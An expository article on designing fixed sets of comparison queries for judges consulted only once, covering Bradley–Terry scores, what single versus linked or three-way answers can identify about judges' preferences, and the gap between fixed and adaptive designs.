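# Non-adaptive query design for judges who can be consulted only once

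## What it means to fix the questions before any judge answers

Non-adaptive query design means choosing all the questions before any of them is answered. It is a branch of experimental design, the part of statistics concerned with choosing what to measure when measurements cost money. The learner is the person or program that collects the answers and draws conclusions from them. A judge is a person or model whose answers the learner wants to learn from, a query is one question to a judge, and the budget is the number of queries the learner can make.

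*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) surveys the usual way to train a language model on such answers. Judges pick the better of two replies, and developers fit a reward model (a second model that scores replies) to those picks. They then train the language model to produce replies that score highly. To evaluate finished models, developers collect the same kind of judgement on replies from different systems and rank the systems by the results.

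Most of what follows uses one small example. An AI assistant has produced 20 candidate replies to a prompt, and a learner wants to know how good they are. The learner has 400 judges, each of whom will read two of the replies and say which is better. Twenty replies form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, so 400 comparisons cover every pair twice, with 20 left over. Two opinions are weak evidence about which reply in a pair is better, so it matters which pairs the judges see and how the learner combines answers across pairs.

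### Fixed and adaptive designs

In a fixed design, the learner chooses all 400 queries before the first judge answers, whereas an adaptive design lets later queries depend on earlier answers.

A fixed design can still involve chance. *Crowdsourcing Feature Discovery via Adaptively Chosen Comparisons* (2015) defines a non-adaptive algorithm as one that specifies its queries in advance, where the queries may be random but may not depend on previous answers. A written list of 400 pairs meets this definition, and so does random sampling from the 190 pairs if the learner writes down the probabilities beforehand and doesn't change them. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) use random sampling in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*. So do Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, where they draw pairs of replies independently from one distribution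 and send them all out for labelling together.

A fixed design can treat pairs differently. The learner may use anything available at the start, such as a numerical description of each reply (a feature vector) or the results of an older study, but not the current judges' answers.

Fixing many queries together changes how useful each one is. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) covers evaluations that are sent out in batches. Its procedure adds evaluations to a batch one at a time, before the results of those already in it are known. It updates the candidates' scores after every addition, because scoring each candidate as if it were the only evaluation would direct several of them at the same uncertainty. The same problem arises in the running example. If the most informative single query compares reply 3 with reply 7, 400 copies of it would still give the learner no information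 about the other 18 replies.

### One round, one visit, one answer

"The judges can be consulted only once" can mean at least three different things, and they restrict the learner to very different degrees.

Fixing the questions before any judge answers can mean sending all queries in one round. *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (2022) describes a round as a batch of comparisons to which the learner commits. The learner receives feedback on the whole batch at once and only then chooses the next batch. A fixed design has only one batch.

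Fixing the questions before any judge answers can mean that the learner can consult each judge only once. Ebadian, Halpern and Micha call this kind of procedure single-pass in *Metric Distortion with Elicited Pairwise Comparisons*. The 300th judge may still get a query that depends on the first 299 judges' answers.

"Consulted only once" can also mean that each judge gives a single answer. This limits how much one judge contributes, but it doesn't require the learner to fix every question in advance. Suppose the 400 judges arrive over a week. The learner spreads the first 200 over all the pairs, finds on Wednesday that replies 4, 11 and 17 are ahead, and asks the other 200 only about pairs among those three. This design is adaptive even though each judge answers only once, because the later questions depend on the earlier answers.

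The learner can take this much further. Ebadian and colleagues give a single-pass algorithm for choosing one winner. With 20 replies, 400 judges and one query per judge, it becomes a series of winner-stays-on contests. Twenty-one judges compare two replies, the next 21 compare the majority's choice with a third reply, and so on. The 19 contests take 19 rounds and use 399 judges, each of whom answers only one question.

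Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, shows the same thing at scale. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024, fewer than three per user on average. Their sampling rule uses the votes so far to pick the next pair of models. The chance of showing a pair is proportional to how much one more vote would narrow the confidence interval for that pair. If two pairs have equally noisy votes, but the first has one vote and the second has ten, the rule is about 20 times as likely to pick the first. This works even if each visitor votes only once, because the rule only needs visitors to arrive one after another.

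Across-judge adaptivity means that one judge's queries may depend on other judges' answers. Within-judge adaptivity means that a judge's later queries may depend on that judge's own earlier answers. Ebadian and colleagues call these "inter-agent" and "intra-agent" adaptivity. A fixed design has neither. In the running example nobody answers a second query, so within-judge adaptivity is impossible, and an adaptive design can differ from a fixed one only by adapting across judges. With five queries per judge, a design could adapt within judges alone. All 400 judges could then work at the same time, each on questions that depend on their own previous answers but not on anyone else's. Giving up across-judge adaptivity weakens the worst-case guarantees of Ebadian and colleagues more than giving up within-judge adaptivity does.

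### Why ask only once

The plainest reason for consulting a judge only once is that judges leave. Ebadian and colleagues give the example of Polis, a platform where people vote on one another's comments about a public issue and the organisers cannot count on hearing from a participant again. The problem is often worse in preference data for AI training. According to *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026), collectors typically do not keep annotator identifiers, so a data set may hold as little as one bit per person, recording which of two replies they preferred. The learner cannot return to a judge who has left, but can still change the questions for later judges.

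A learner cannot adapt its questions when all the answers arrive at once, as when 400 people do their comparisons on the same afternoon. Han and colleagues note that developers often assemble comparisons in batches before labelling starts, because coordinating human labellers is costly, and it is easier when the pairs are ready in advance. Giving the work to many people in parallel need not waste labels. *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (2021) simulated one evaluation in which a single worker labels everything and another in which each request goes to a different worker. In one setting, the single worker needed 344 labels on average and the separate workers needed 338, a difference well inside the error bars. The simulated workers had accuracies between 0.8 and 1, so the result does not cover boredom or carelessness.

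When the judges are models, the reason to fix the questions in advance is mostly price. Anthropic's *Batch processing* documentation describes a 50% discount on requests that customers submit together for asynchronous processing, and it lists large-scale evaluations among the uses. The discount favours few rounds over many, but a learner can still submit a second batch after reading the answers to the first.

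Another reason is that questions affect the answers to later ones. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, recounts a September 1997 Gallup poll that asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half the respondents were asked about Clinton first, and half about Gore first. Clinton got 50% when he came first and 57% when he came second; Gore got 68% first and 60% second. Position alone reduced the gap between the two men from 18 points when each came first to 3 points when each came second. Labelling work seems to have the same problem, though the evidence is thinner. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator remarked that they tended to give texts lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective ones.

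Model judges may also drift when they assess many items in one conversation and can see their earlier answers. *AMEL* (2026) had three language models judge 21 items in sequence. When the clearly positive items came first and the clearly negative ones last, the share of "no" answers rose from 0.07 to 1.0 by the fourteenth item. When positive and negative items were interleaved, the trend disappeared. *AMEL* attributes the rise to bias that builds up over the conversation. The rise is weak evidence for this, because an unbiased judge would also say "no" more often as the items became more negative. Measured bias also differed significantly between the two orderings, which is stronger evidence.

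Order effects are the most direct reason for asking only one query per judge, since no earlier question can then influence the answer. With several queries per judge, a learner using a fixed design can rotate the order across judges, as Gallup did, and measure the effect or average it out. This is much harder when each judge's earlier answers determine the next question, because the effect of a question's position is then mixed with the effect of the judge's opinions.

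Fairness can be another reason to fix the queries in advance. Ebadian and colleagues point out that when a person's queries do not depend on other people's responses, the system treats that person the same whether they arrive early or late. A learner who must later defend the result, say to participants in a public consultation, may care more about this than about saving a few queries.

Finally, a program can compute a non-adaptive policy before collection starts, which Mukherjee and colleagues list among the advantages of such policies. People can then read all 400 queries and throw out a garbled or offensive reply before any judge sees it. In an adaptive design, they can review the rule and the stock of possible queries, but they don't know which ones the judges will get.

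### From answers to scores

With two answers per pair, the learner needs some way to let answers about different pairs support each other. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every reply $i$ a score $s_i$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers reply $i$ to reply $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}.$$

Suppose reply 3 has score 1.2 and reply 7 has score 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so under the model a judge prefers reply 3 with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) ≈ 0.69. Equal scores give 0.5. Score differences also add up across pairs. If reply 12 scores −0.1, it is 0.5 below reply 7 and therefore 1.3 below reply 3, so a judge should prefer reply 3 to reply 12 about 79% of the time, even if no judge ever compares those two.

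That is a strong assumption, and it fails in a systematic way. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested it on 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. The language model Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while the two models' results against shared opponents implied only 60.3%. Between versions of a single model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times what the scores implied, which turns a predicted 70% into 76%. Drawing on choice theory, Bakshi and colleagues suggest that judges compare near-copies on the few details that differ, so a small advantage shows up clearly. Twenty replies from one assistant to one prompt could well be near-copies, but the paper leaves it as a hypothesis that the effect carries over to replies within a single prompt. Correcting for the effect barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so it matters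 less to a learner who only wants a ranking than to one who wants to know by how much a reply wins.

An estimate is the learner's best guess at an unknown quantity, computed from the answers. If 13 of 20 judges prefer reply 3 to reply 7, the estimate of the preference probability is 13/20 = 0.65, and the matching estimate of the score difference is log(13/7) ≈ 0.62. The usual method for estimating all 20 scores together is maximum likelihood, which finds the scores that make the observed answers most probable. Comparisons of reply 3 with reply 12, and of reply 12 with reply 7, then also help estimate the score difference between replies 3 and 7.

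The standard error of an estimate is the typical amount it would vary if the learner repeated the whole exercise with fresh judges. For a share $p$ among $n$ independent answers it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or about 0.11 for 13 out of 20. Two standard errors either way gives a range of 0.44 to 0.86, which includes 0.5, so a 13–7 vote does not establish that reply 3 is better. Four times as many judges would halve the error. The learner can calculate the standard error from $n$ and a rough guess at $p$, and so can compare fixed designs before anyone has answered. Chiang and colleagues report "sandwich" standard errors for their Bradley–Terry scores, which stay valid in large samples even when the model is somewhat wrong. These measure the uncertainty in the best-fitting scores, so they can be small even when the model fits badly.

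More judges shrink a standard error, but they can't make a quantity identifiable, meaning that unlimited answers to the chosen queries would determine it. Bradley–Terry scores are not identifiable, because adding 5 to all 20 scores leaves every predicted probability the same. Comparisons can determine only the differences between scores. This is mostly harmless, and Chiang and colleagues set one score to zero. A worse problem arises if the judges compare replies 1 to 10 only among themselves and replies 11 to 20 only among themselves. The learner can then rank the replies within each group but can't learn which group is better, which comparisons across the groups would have shown. Limiting each judge to one answer also restricts what the learner can identify. Ge and colleagues prove that, in their model, such answers can identify the average preference but not how widely the judges differ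 around it.

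## Deciding what to learn, and whether one answer per judge can reveal it

The learner must first decide what to learn from the answers. In the running example, the learner might want the average preference of the 400 judges, the spread of preferences around that average, the groups the judges fall into, or just the best reply. One comparison per judge is enough to learn some of these but not others, no matter how many judges there are.

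Suppose half the judges value reply 3 at 10 and the other half at 0, while everybody values reply 7 at 5. Both replies average 5. A developer who has to show everyone the same reply may prefer reply 7, because no judge values it at 0. Ge and colleagues express that caution as risk-adjusted welfare, the average value minus some multiple of the standard deviation across judges. With a multiple of 0.2, reply 3 gets 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 4 and reply 7 gets 5. A developer who can offer both replies would rather know that two groups exist. If each judge takes the reply they prefer, half get 10 and half get 5, for an average of 7.5.

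Even "the best reply" is ambiguous, because the reply with the highest average value may not be the one that wins the most comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of judge. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values the short summary at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each average 1.33, while the medium one averages 1. Yet under the Bradley–Terry model the medium summary wins about 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, so a learner that ranks summaries by wins would choose the one with the lowest average.

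### Judges as points on a sphere

Ge and colleagues assume that preferences depend on known features of the replies. Each reply has a vector $\phi$ of $d$ numerical features, and each judge has a vector $\theta$ of $d$ weights. The judge's utility for a reply, or how much the judge values it, is $\theta \cdot \phi$, the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. If the two features are detail and formality, a judge with weights (1, 0) likes detail and doesn't care about formality, while a judge with weights (−1, 0) wants as little detail as possible.

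Doubling all of a judge's weights wouldn't change the judge's choices, so Ge and colleagues give every weight vector $\theta$ a length of 1. Each judge is then a point on a sphere, or on a circle when there are two features. The answer to a comparison of replies $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ depends only on the direction of the difference $q = \phi_1 - \phi_2$, and the judge says yes (the first reply is better) when $\theta \cdot q \geq 0$. Each query therefore cuts the sphere in half, and the answer shows which half the judge is in.

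The most demanding assumption is that the learner can produce a query for any direction. The learner can vary the prompt as well as the replies, but 20 fixed replies to one prompt give only 190 directions and their reverses. If none of the 20 is both detailed and informal, the learner may be unable to query some directions. Ge and colleagues list learning from a restricted set of queries as an open problem. Their negative results are safer to rely on than their positive ones, because a learner who can't identify something with every direction available can't identify it with fewer.

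Under these assumptions, one comparison per judge identifies the average preference $\bar\theta$. The learner sends each judge a direction drawn uniformly at random. The directions to which a judge says yes fill the half of the sphere centred on that judge, so on average they point at the judge. Averaging over all judges as well gives

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{c_d}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\theta \cdot q \geq 0\}\; q\big],$$

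where $c_d$ is a known constant that corrects the length ($1/\pi$ for two features). The average utility of any reply is then $\bar\theta \cdot \phi$, even for replies that no judge has seen. The queries don't depend on any answers, so a fixed design is enough.

To estimate $\bar\theta$ within an error $\varepsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$, the learner needs on the order of $(d/\varepsilon^2)\log(1/\delta)$ judges, so doubling the number of features $d$ doubles the number of judges. With ten features, the estimate averages a vector of length about 7.7 for each yes and zero for each no. Over 400 judges, the typical error is about √(7.7² / 2 / 400) ≈ 0.27, while the true $\bar\theta$ has length at most 1. So 400 judges are enough to find a strong common preference but not a weak one.

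### What single comparisons leave out

A judge at $\theta$ who says yes to a query says no to the reverse query, which swaps the two replies. A judge at the opposite point of the sphere, $-\theta$, gives the opposite answer to both. Two opposite judges therefore give one yes and one no to any query. If a population is symmetric about the origin, with judges at $\theta$ as common as judges at $-\theta$, every query splits it 50:50.

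Two different populations on the circle of detail and formality can both split 50:50 on every query. In the first, judges are spread evenly round the circle, so they combine the two tastes in every possible way. In the second, half the judges sit in a small cluster around (1, 0) and half in a small cluster around (−1, 0), so half want more detail, half want less, and nobody cares much about formality. (If they sat exactly at those points, a query about formality alone would leave them all undecided.) Adaptive design doesn't help tell the populations apart, because the answers give the learner nothing to adapt to.

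The average preference is zero in both populations, so every reply has an average utility of zero, but some replies divide the judges more than others. For a reply with features (0, 1), which is formal and has an average level of detail, the standard deviation of utility is about 0.71 in the first population and almost zero in the second. A cautious developer would choose that reply for the second population but would have no safe choice for the first.

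Ge and colleagues call the average of the weights the population's first moment. Single comparisons don't reveal the second moment, the average of the weights' pairwise products, which the learner needs to calculate the variance of utility. This is true even when only some of the judges form opposite pairs, because moving those pairs elsewhere on the sphere can change the second moment without changing any single-query result.

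### Two linked answers or one graded answer

Two comparisons from the same judge are enough to tell the two populations apart. The query (1, 1) offers a reply that is more detailed and more formal than the alternative, and (1, −1) offers one that is more detailed and less formal. A judge says yes to both only if the weight on detail is positive and at least as large in magnitude as the weight on formality. Those judges occupy the quarter of the circle centred on (1, 0), which contains a quarter of the first population and half of the second. The learner has to store each judge's two answers as a pair, because the totals for each query are still 50:50.

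Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per judge identify the entire distribution of judges, not just the second moment. Single answers identify every odd moment, such as the average of $\theta_1$ or of $\theta_1^3$, but not the even ones, such as the average of $\theta_1^2$, because these stay the same when a judge moves to the opposite point. But an even-degree product can be split into two odd-degree factors, as in $\theta_1^2 = \theta_1 \times \theta_1$, so the learner can estimate its average from two answers by the same judge, using one answer for each factor.

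A graded answer can do the same with one query. In Ge and colleagues' version, the judge says whether the first reply is better by at least some threshold $\tau$. A judge who finds the replies nearly equal would say no to both the query and its reverse, so opposite judges no longer cancel out. The results for the two populations with $\tau = 0.5$ are as follows.

| Question put to each judge | Evenly spread judges | Judges at two opposite points |
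|---|---|---|
| Yes to (1, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Yes to (1, −1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Yes to both | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| (1, 0) better by at least 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| (0, 1) better by at least 0.5 | 1/3 | 0 |

Graded answers need stronger assumptions. The threshold must mean the same thing to every judge, and the learner must control both the size and the direction of the difference between the two replies. Any threshold between 0 and 1 identifies the first two moments, but certain thresholds fail to identify some higher moments. Close to those thresholds the estimate becomes very noisy, which is why Ge and colleagues give no sample size for graded queries.

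With linked comparisons, the number of judges needed to learn the second moment grows roughly in proportion to $d/\varepsilon^2$, as it does for the average. Learning risk-adjusted welfare requires more judges, because the square root in the standard deviation magnifies small errors. Halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as many judges, rather than the usual four times.

Groups of judges can be much harder to find. Four equal groups at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have the same first three moments as judges spread evenly round the circle, so the learner needs the fourth moment to detect the groups. Ge and colleagues' bound for the fourth moment grows with $d^2$ when each judge makes four comparisons, but with $(d+1)^{14}$ when each makes two. For ten features, these factors are 100 and about 380 trillion. These are upper bounds and may be far too pessimistic, but a learner who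 wants to find groups should ask each judge more than two queries. Choosing a set of replies so that most judges find one they like is harder still. The guarantee for this uses on the order of $2d/\varepsilon$ moments when utilities are at most 1, which is 200 moments for ten features and an error of 0.1.

### Judges who care by different amounts

Even the result for the average depends on every $\theta$ having length 1. Shirali and colleagues let different types of judge have any utilities. They prove that a learner who gets only one anonymous answer per judge then can't even learn how the replies rank by average utility.

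Suppose 80% of judges mildly prefer reply 3 to reply 7 and would pick it with probability 0.65, a score difference of 0.62 under Bradley–Terry. The other 20% strongly prefer reply 7 and would pick reply 3 with probability 0.02, a difference of −3.89. Reply 3 is expected to get 52.4% of the votes, although the average difference is 0.8 × 0.62 − 0.2 × 3.89 ≈ −0.28, in favour of reply 7. If all judges were alike and picked reply 3 with probability 0.524, the expected vote split would be the same, but the average difference would favour reply 3.

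The two papers reach different conclusions because they use different models. In Ge and colleagues' model, all judges care equally strongly overall, so a judge who barely distinguishes reply 3 from reply 7 must care more about some other difference, which queries in other directions can detect. Shirali and colleagues' result applies better when there are 20 fixed replies and judges may differ greatly in how strongly they care.

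A learner can still fit Bradley–Terry scores in that situation, but with enough data the scores rank replies by Borda count rather than average utility. A reply's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives in the data, so the ranking depends on which alternatives the learner included. In one example by Shirali and colleagues, one type of judge values three replies at 6, 1 and 4, and another values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second reply ranks first if the third makes up 2% of the alternatives, but the first reply ranks first if the third makes up 4%, and more data does not change this. Shirali and colleagues also estimated preferences from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. A different mix of alternatives could change the ranking of the answers for 306 of 1,519 questions, and the top answer for 136. *The Sign Estimator*, which studies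 the same problem, finds that standard fitting gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

Shirali and colleagues hoped to correct the fit by estimating the variance of score differences across judges, but they prove that no M-estimator can do this consistently from anonymous answers. An M-estimator chooses the parameters that minimise a loss summed over the data, a class that includes maximum likelihood and most methods in practical use. Suppose that, for one pair of replies, half the judges pick reply 3 with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1. The vote is 50:50, just as it would be if every judge were undecided. A loss summed over separate answers is therefore the same in both cases, though the variance of the score difference is 4.83 in the first and zero in the second.

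Their least demanding remedy links each answer to a second answer by the same judge. The learner trains a model to predict how often one judge says yes to both of two queries, then gives the model the same query as both inputs. This gives the average of $p^2$, where $p$ is a judge's chance of saying yes, and subtracting the square of the average $p$ leaves the variance of $p$. Dividing this by the squared slope of the logistic curve gives only an approximate variance of score differences. For the evenly divided judges above, the result is 0.16 / 0.25² = 2.56, about half the true 4.83, so the approximation is least accurate where judges disagree most.

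A more thorough remedy is to have every type of judge label every pair. Shirali and colleagues' training method then recovers the right policy for the average utility, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that with more than three types, any such method that trains the language model directly, without a reward model for each type, must discard the rest. If five types each say yes half the time, they agree on one pair in 16. In a test with three simulated types who liked long, short and medium-length text, the method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. The researchers built the training data by redrawing the three types' answers until they matched, so the comparison doesn't count the discarded answers.

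The learner can avoid the waste by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores. This requires training and storing several models, and it works only if the learner knows each judge's type.

### A favourite out of three

Instead of making a second query, the learner can add a third reply to the first query. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, study judges whose weights can have any length and who choose with Bradley–Terry noise. Even with this noise, if half the judges have weights $\beta$ and half have $-\beta$, every comparison between two replies comes out 50:50, whatever $\beta$ is. But if each judge picks a favourite from three replies, the choices of unlimited judges determine the whole distribution of weights. Chidambaram and colleagues take this result from an econometrics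 theorem that Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari proved in 2012.

Suppose the replies are short, medium and long, with a length feature of −1, 0 and 1. Half the judges put a weight of 2 on length and half put −2. Only about 12% will choose the medium reply, whereas a third would if nobody cared about length. Comparisons of two replies come out 50:50 in both cases. A judge who picks reply 3 from replies 3, 7 and 12 also gives two linked answers, preferring 3 to 7 and 3 to 12, without having to rank 7 and 12.

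The theorem requires the features of the replies to vary in every direction around zero, which is again hard to achieve with 20 fixed replies. Very strong preferences must also be rare enough for the moments to determine the distribution. Finally, the replies shown to a judge must be independent of the judge's preferences, which a learner can ensure by assigning queries at random. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about correlations between preferences, such as whether judges who like reply 3 also tend to like reply 7. It shows that best-of-three choices can identify these correlations but pairwise comparisons can't, and it provides an efficient estimator with finite-sample guarantees.

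Groups that can be identified in principle may still be hard to find in practice. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personalities, two of which had exactly opposite tastes, and took one answer from each simulated judge. Their algorithm sorts the answers into hidden groups and trains a model for each. When judges compared two items, its accuracy for the opposed personalities was 51.5% and 55.0%, close to guessing. When judges chose a favourite from three, it was 58.4% for both. Accuracy for the third personality fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained on more data, with the true groups known, reached 71% to 77%. The third item helped with the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but one answer per judge still left most of the difference between them unlearned.

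Even three-way choices are not enough if the learner wants each judge's own weights and not just the distribution of weights across judges. Chidambaram and colleagues note that each judge must then answer at least as many varied comparisons as there are features.

### Lasting disagreement and hidden ties

A 50:50 vote between replies 3 and 7 may mean that all the judges waver and might answer differently on another day, that half firmly prefer reply 3 and half firmly prefer reply 7, or that they all think the replies equal and pick one only because the form has no other option. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that one forced choice per judge can't distinguish these cases, even though a developer might want to average out the wavering in the first, personalise replies in the second and ask a better question in the third.

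They describe each query by three numbers. The first, $\mu$, is the share of judges who prefer the first reply minus the share who prefer the second. The second, $\tau$, measures lasting disagreement: it is the variance across judges of each judge's own average answer, counting a preference for the first reply as 1, for the second as −1 and a tie as 0. The third, $\alpha$, is the share who would declare a tie, refuse or call the replies incomparable if they could. Forced choices determine only $\mu$. The other two can take any values from zero up that satisfy

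$$\alpha \leq 1 - |\mu|, \qquad \tau \leq 1 - \alpha - \mu^2.$$

A 60:40 vote gives $\mu = 0.2$. Hidden ties could then make up 0% to 80% of the answers. If there are no ties, $\tau$ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.96.

The learner finds $\tau$ by asking some judges the same query twice. The rate at which two different judges disagree, minus the rate at which judges contradict themselves, equals $\tau/2$. In a 60:40 vote, different judges disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. If judges contradict themselves 20% of the time, $\tau$ is 2 × 0.28 = 0.56, which means that much of the disagreement is lasting. The calculation assumes that a judge's two answers are independent given the judge's settled view. If a judge remembers the first answer and repeats it, a temporary preference will look like a lasting one.

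A tie option reveals $\alpha$ directly, but in this model it gives no information about $\tau$, so the learner needs both ties and repeats to find all three numbers. Ge and colleagues' model suggests that ties can sometimes be more informative. If judges declare a tie whenever the difference in utility is below some common threshold, a definite preference is equivalent to a graded yes, which identifies the spread. This equivalence fails if they declare ties out of haste or because the replies are hard to compare.

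Suppose the learner wants to know, with 95% confidence, whether $\tau$ and $\alpha$ for one query lie above chosen thresholds, and the true values are at least 0.1 away from them. Saravanan and colleagues' guarantee then requires about 61,000 single answers, 15,000 repeated pairs and 960 answers with a tie option. Their simulations needed only 512 single answers per query and at most 64 of each other kind, but the data were generated under the same assumptions as the proofs, without human judges. Either way, 400 judges can't provide enough answers for 190 pairs. The learner would have to pick a few pairs that matter and collect repeats only on those.

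### Choosing the form of answer

One comparison per judge is enough if the learner acts only on the average preference or chooses the reply that wins most often. In either case, the learner should decide in advance how often each reply appears, because when judges differ, those frequencies can change which reply wins.

If the spread of preferences could change the decision, the learner should by default ask each judge for two different comparisons. This doesn't require judges to share a scale or weigh three replies at once. Both queries can go out in the same fixed batch, and the learner only needs a record that the two answers came from the same person, without a name. A learner looking for groups of judges should ask each judge for more than two comparisons.

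When each judge can answer only one query, the learner should ask for a favourite out of three replies, though this gives the judge one more reply to read than a pair would. A full ranking of the three adds one more comparison, and the learner can ask for it if judges give it readily. A graded answer avoids the extra reading but is worth using only if the learner can define "much better" so that judges apply it the same way.

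The learner should add a tie option to any of these if indifference would lead to a different decision from disagreement. The analysis then needs a model that allows ties, such as the extension of Bradley–Terry by Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*. If the decision depends on whether disagreement about a particular pair will last, the learner should also ask some judges about that pair twice, with other queries in between so that they are less likely to repeat their first answer from memory.

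## Estimating how many queries a fixed set needs

Once the learner has decided what to learn, the next step is to estimate how many queries a fixed design will take, and how many fewer an adaptive design would take. The adaptivity gap is the number of queries in the best fixed design divided by the number in the best adaptive design that gives the same result. If a fixed design needs 300 queries and an adaptive one needs 100, the gap is 3. In the problems below, the gap ranges from 1 to more than 100, depending mainly on what the learner wants to know and which questions the judges can answer.

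### Asking every question in the tree

An adaptive design made of yes-or-no questions is a tree. The first question leads to one of two second questions, each of those leads to one of two third questions, and so on. If the learner asks $t$ questions along any path, the whole tree contains

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{t-1} = 2^t - 1$$

questions. A learner who must fix the questions in advance can ask all of them, wait for the answers, and then follow the path that the adaptive design would have taken. So $2^t - 1$ fixed questions can always replace $t$ adaptive ones. This works even if judges make mistakes, as long as the answer to a question doesn't depend on what else the learner asks.

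The bound grows quickly, from 1,023 for ten adaptive questions to more than a million for twenty. But it is often far too high, because the same question appears in many places in the tree. In the running example, an adaptive design with 400 comparisons has a tree of $2^{400} - 1$ questions, but there are only 190 pairs of replies to ask about. A learner who collects 400 answers about each pair, from judges drawn at random from the same population, can imitate any adaptive design that makes 400 comparisons. Each time the design requires a comparison, the learner takes an unused answer about that pair. This takes 190 × 400 = 76,000 answers, so the gap in the running example can't exceed a factor of 190.

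Sometimes a fixed set has to include every question in the adaptive learner's decision tree. Suppose an AI agent works through a task in 1,024 steps and makes one mistake that spoils everything after it. A judge who looks at the work after any given step can tell whether the agent has already gone wrong. An adaptive learner asks about step 512, then about step 256 or 768 depending on the answer, and finds the mistake with ten questions. A fixed design has to ask about every step from 1 to 1,023. If it leaves out step 700, the learner can't tell a mistake at step 700 from one at step 701, because the judge would give the same answers about every other step in both cases.

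Ten fixed questions would be enough if the judge could answer a different kind of question, about the binary digits of the faulty step's number. The learner numbers the steps from 0 to 1,023, writes each number with ten binary digits, and asks for each digit whether it is 1 in the faulty step's number. The first question is easy because the judge only has to tell whether the mistake is in the second half. The last question is whether the mistake is at an odd-numbered step. A judge can answer that only by finding the mistake, and could then report the step directly.

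Wrong answers don't remove this gap. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing*, study judges who give the wrong answer with probability $p$, independently each time. One answer then carries at most $1 - H(p)$ bits of information, where

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

When judges are wrong 10% of the time, each answer provides at most about 0.53 bits of information, so the learner needs roughly twice as many answers as with perfect judges. When they are wrong 40% of the time, the limit falls to about 0.03 bits, and the learner needs roughly 34 times as many. Both fixed and adaptive designs need these extra answers. The table shows how the number of queries grows for a fixed $p$ and a fixed chance of failure, leaving out constant factors.

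| What the learner wants to find | Adaptive design | Fixed design |
|---|---|---|
| Where a new reply belongs in an ordered list of $K$ | $\log K$ | $K$ |
| The best of $K$ replies, by comparing pairs | $K$ | between $K^2$ and $K^2 \log K$ |
| The full order of $K$ replies, by comparing pairs | $K \log K$ | $K^2 \log K$ |
| Whether any of $K$ replies is faulty, judging one at a time | $K$ | $K \log K$ |

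The agent's mistake is a problem of the kind in the top row. The result for the best reply depends heavily on its noise model, in which the two best replies each beat all the rest with probability $1 - p$, so only a direct comparison between them can show which is better. The learner doesn't know in advance which two they are, so it must compare every pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons with a third reply also help, so a learner who trusts that model has less reason to expect the number of comparisons it needs to grow as $K^2$.

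### Questions that nothing else can replace

A fixed design needs many queries when only one question can reveal some fact and the learner can't tell in advance which question it will be. Sorting items into groups is the clearest case.

Suppose a learner wants to sort 1,000 faulty replies into 10 groups by kind of mistake. Judges look at two replies and say whether the mistakes are of the same kind. An adaptive learner picks one reply and has the judges compare it with the other 999, which gives the first group. The learner then repeats this with the remaining replies. After nine passes, whatever remains is the tenth group. This takes at most 999 + 998 + … + 991 = 8,955 questions. In general, sorting $n$ items into $k$ groups takes $nk$ adaptive questions, up to a constant factor.

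A fixed design needs all 499,500 pairs. Black, Mazumdar and Saha (2025) give a short proof in *Learning Partitions with Optimal Query and Round Complexities*. Suppose the learner leaves out the pair of replies 3 and 7, and the other 998 replies form one group. Replies 3 and 7 could form a second group together, or each could be in a group of its own. Every other question has the same answer in both cases, so the learner can't distinguish them. Choosing the questions at random doesn't help much, because it still takes on the order of $n^2$ questions.

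This proof needs at least three groups. If the learner knows there are only two, a fixed design can identify both by comparing one reply with the other 999, so the gap disappears.

The proof also relies on tiny groups. If the learner knows that the 10 groups contain 100 replies each, a fixed design can pick 66 replies at random and compare each with every other reply. The chance that this sample misses at least one group is below 1%, and the design takes about 64,000 questions instead of 499,500. Black, Mazumdar and Saha find large groups in the same way. A learner who can accept missing rare kinds of mistake can therefore ask far fewer questions.

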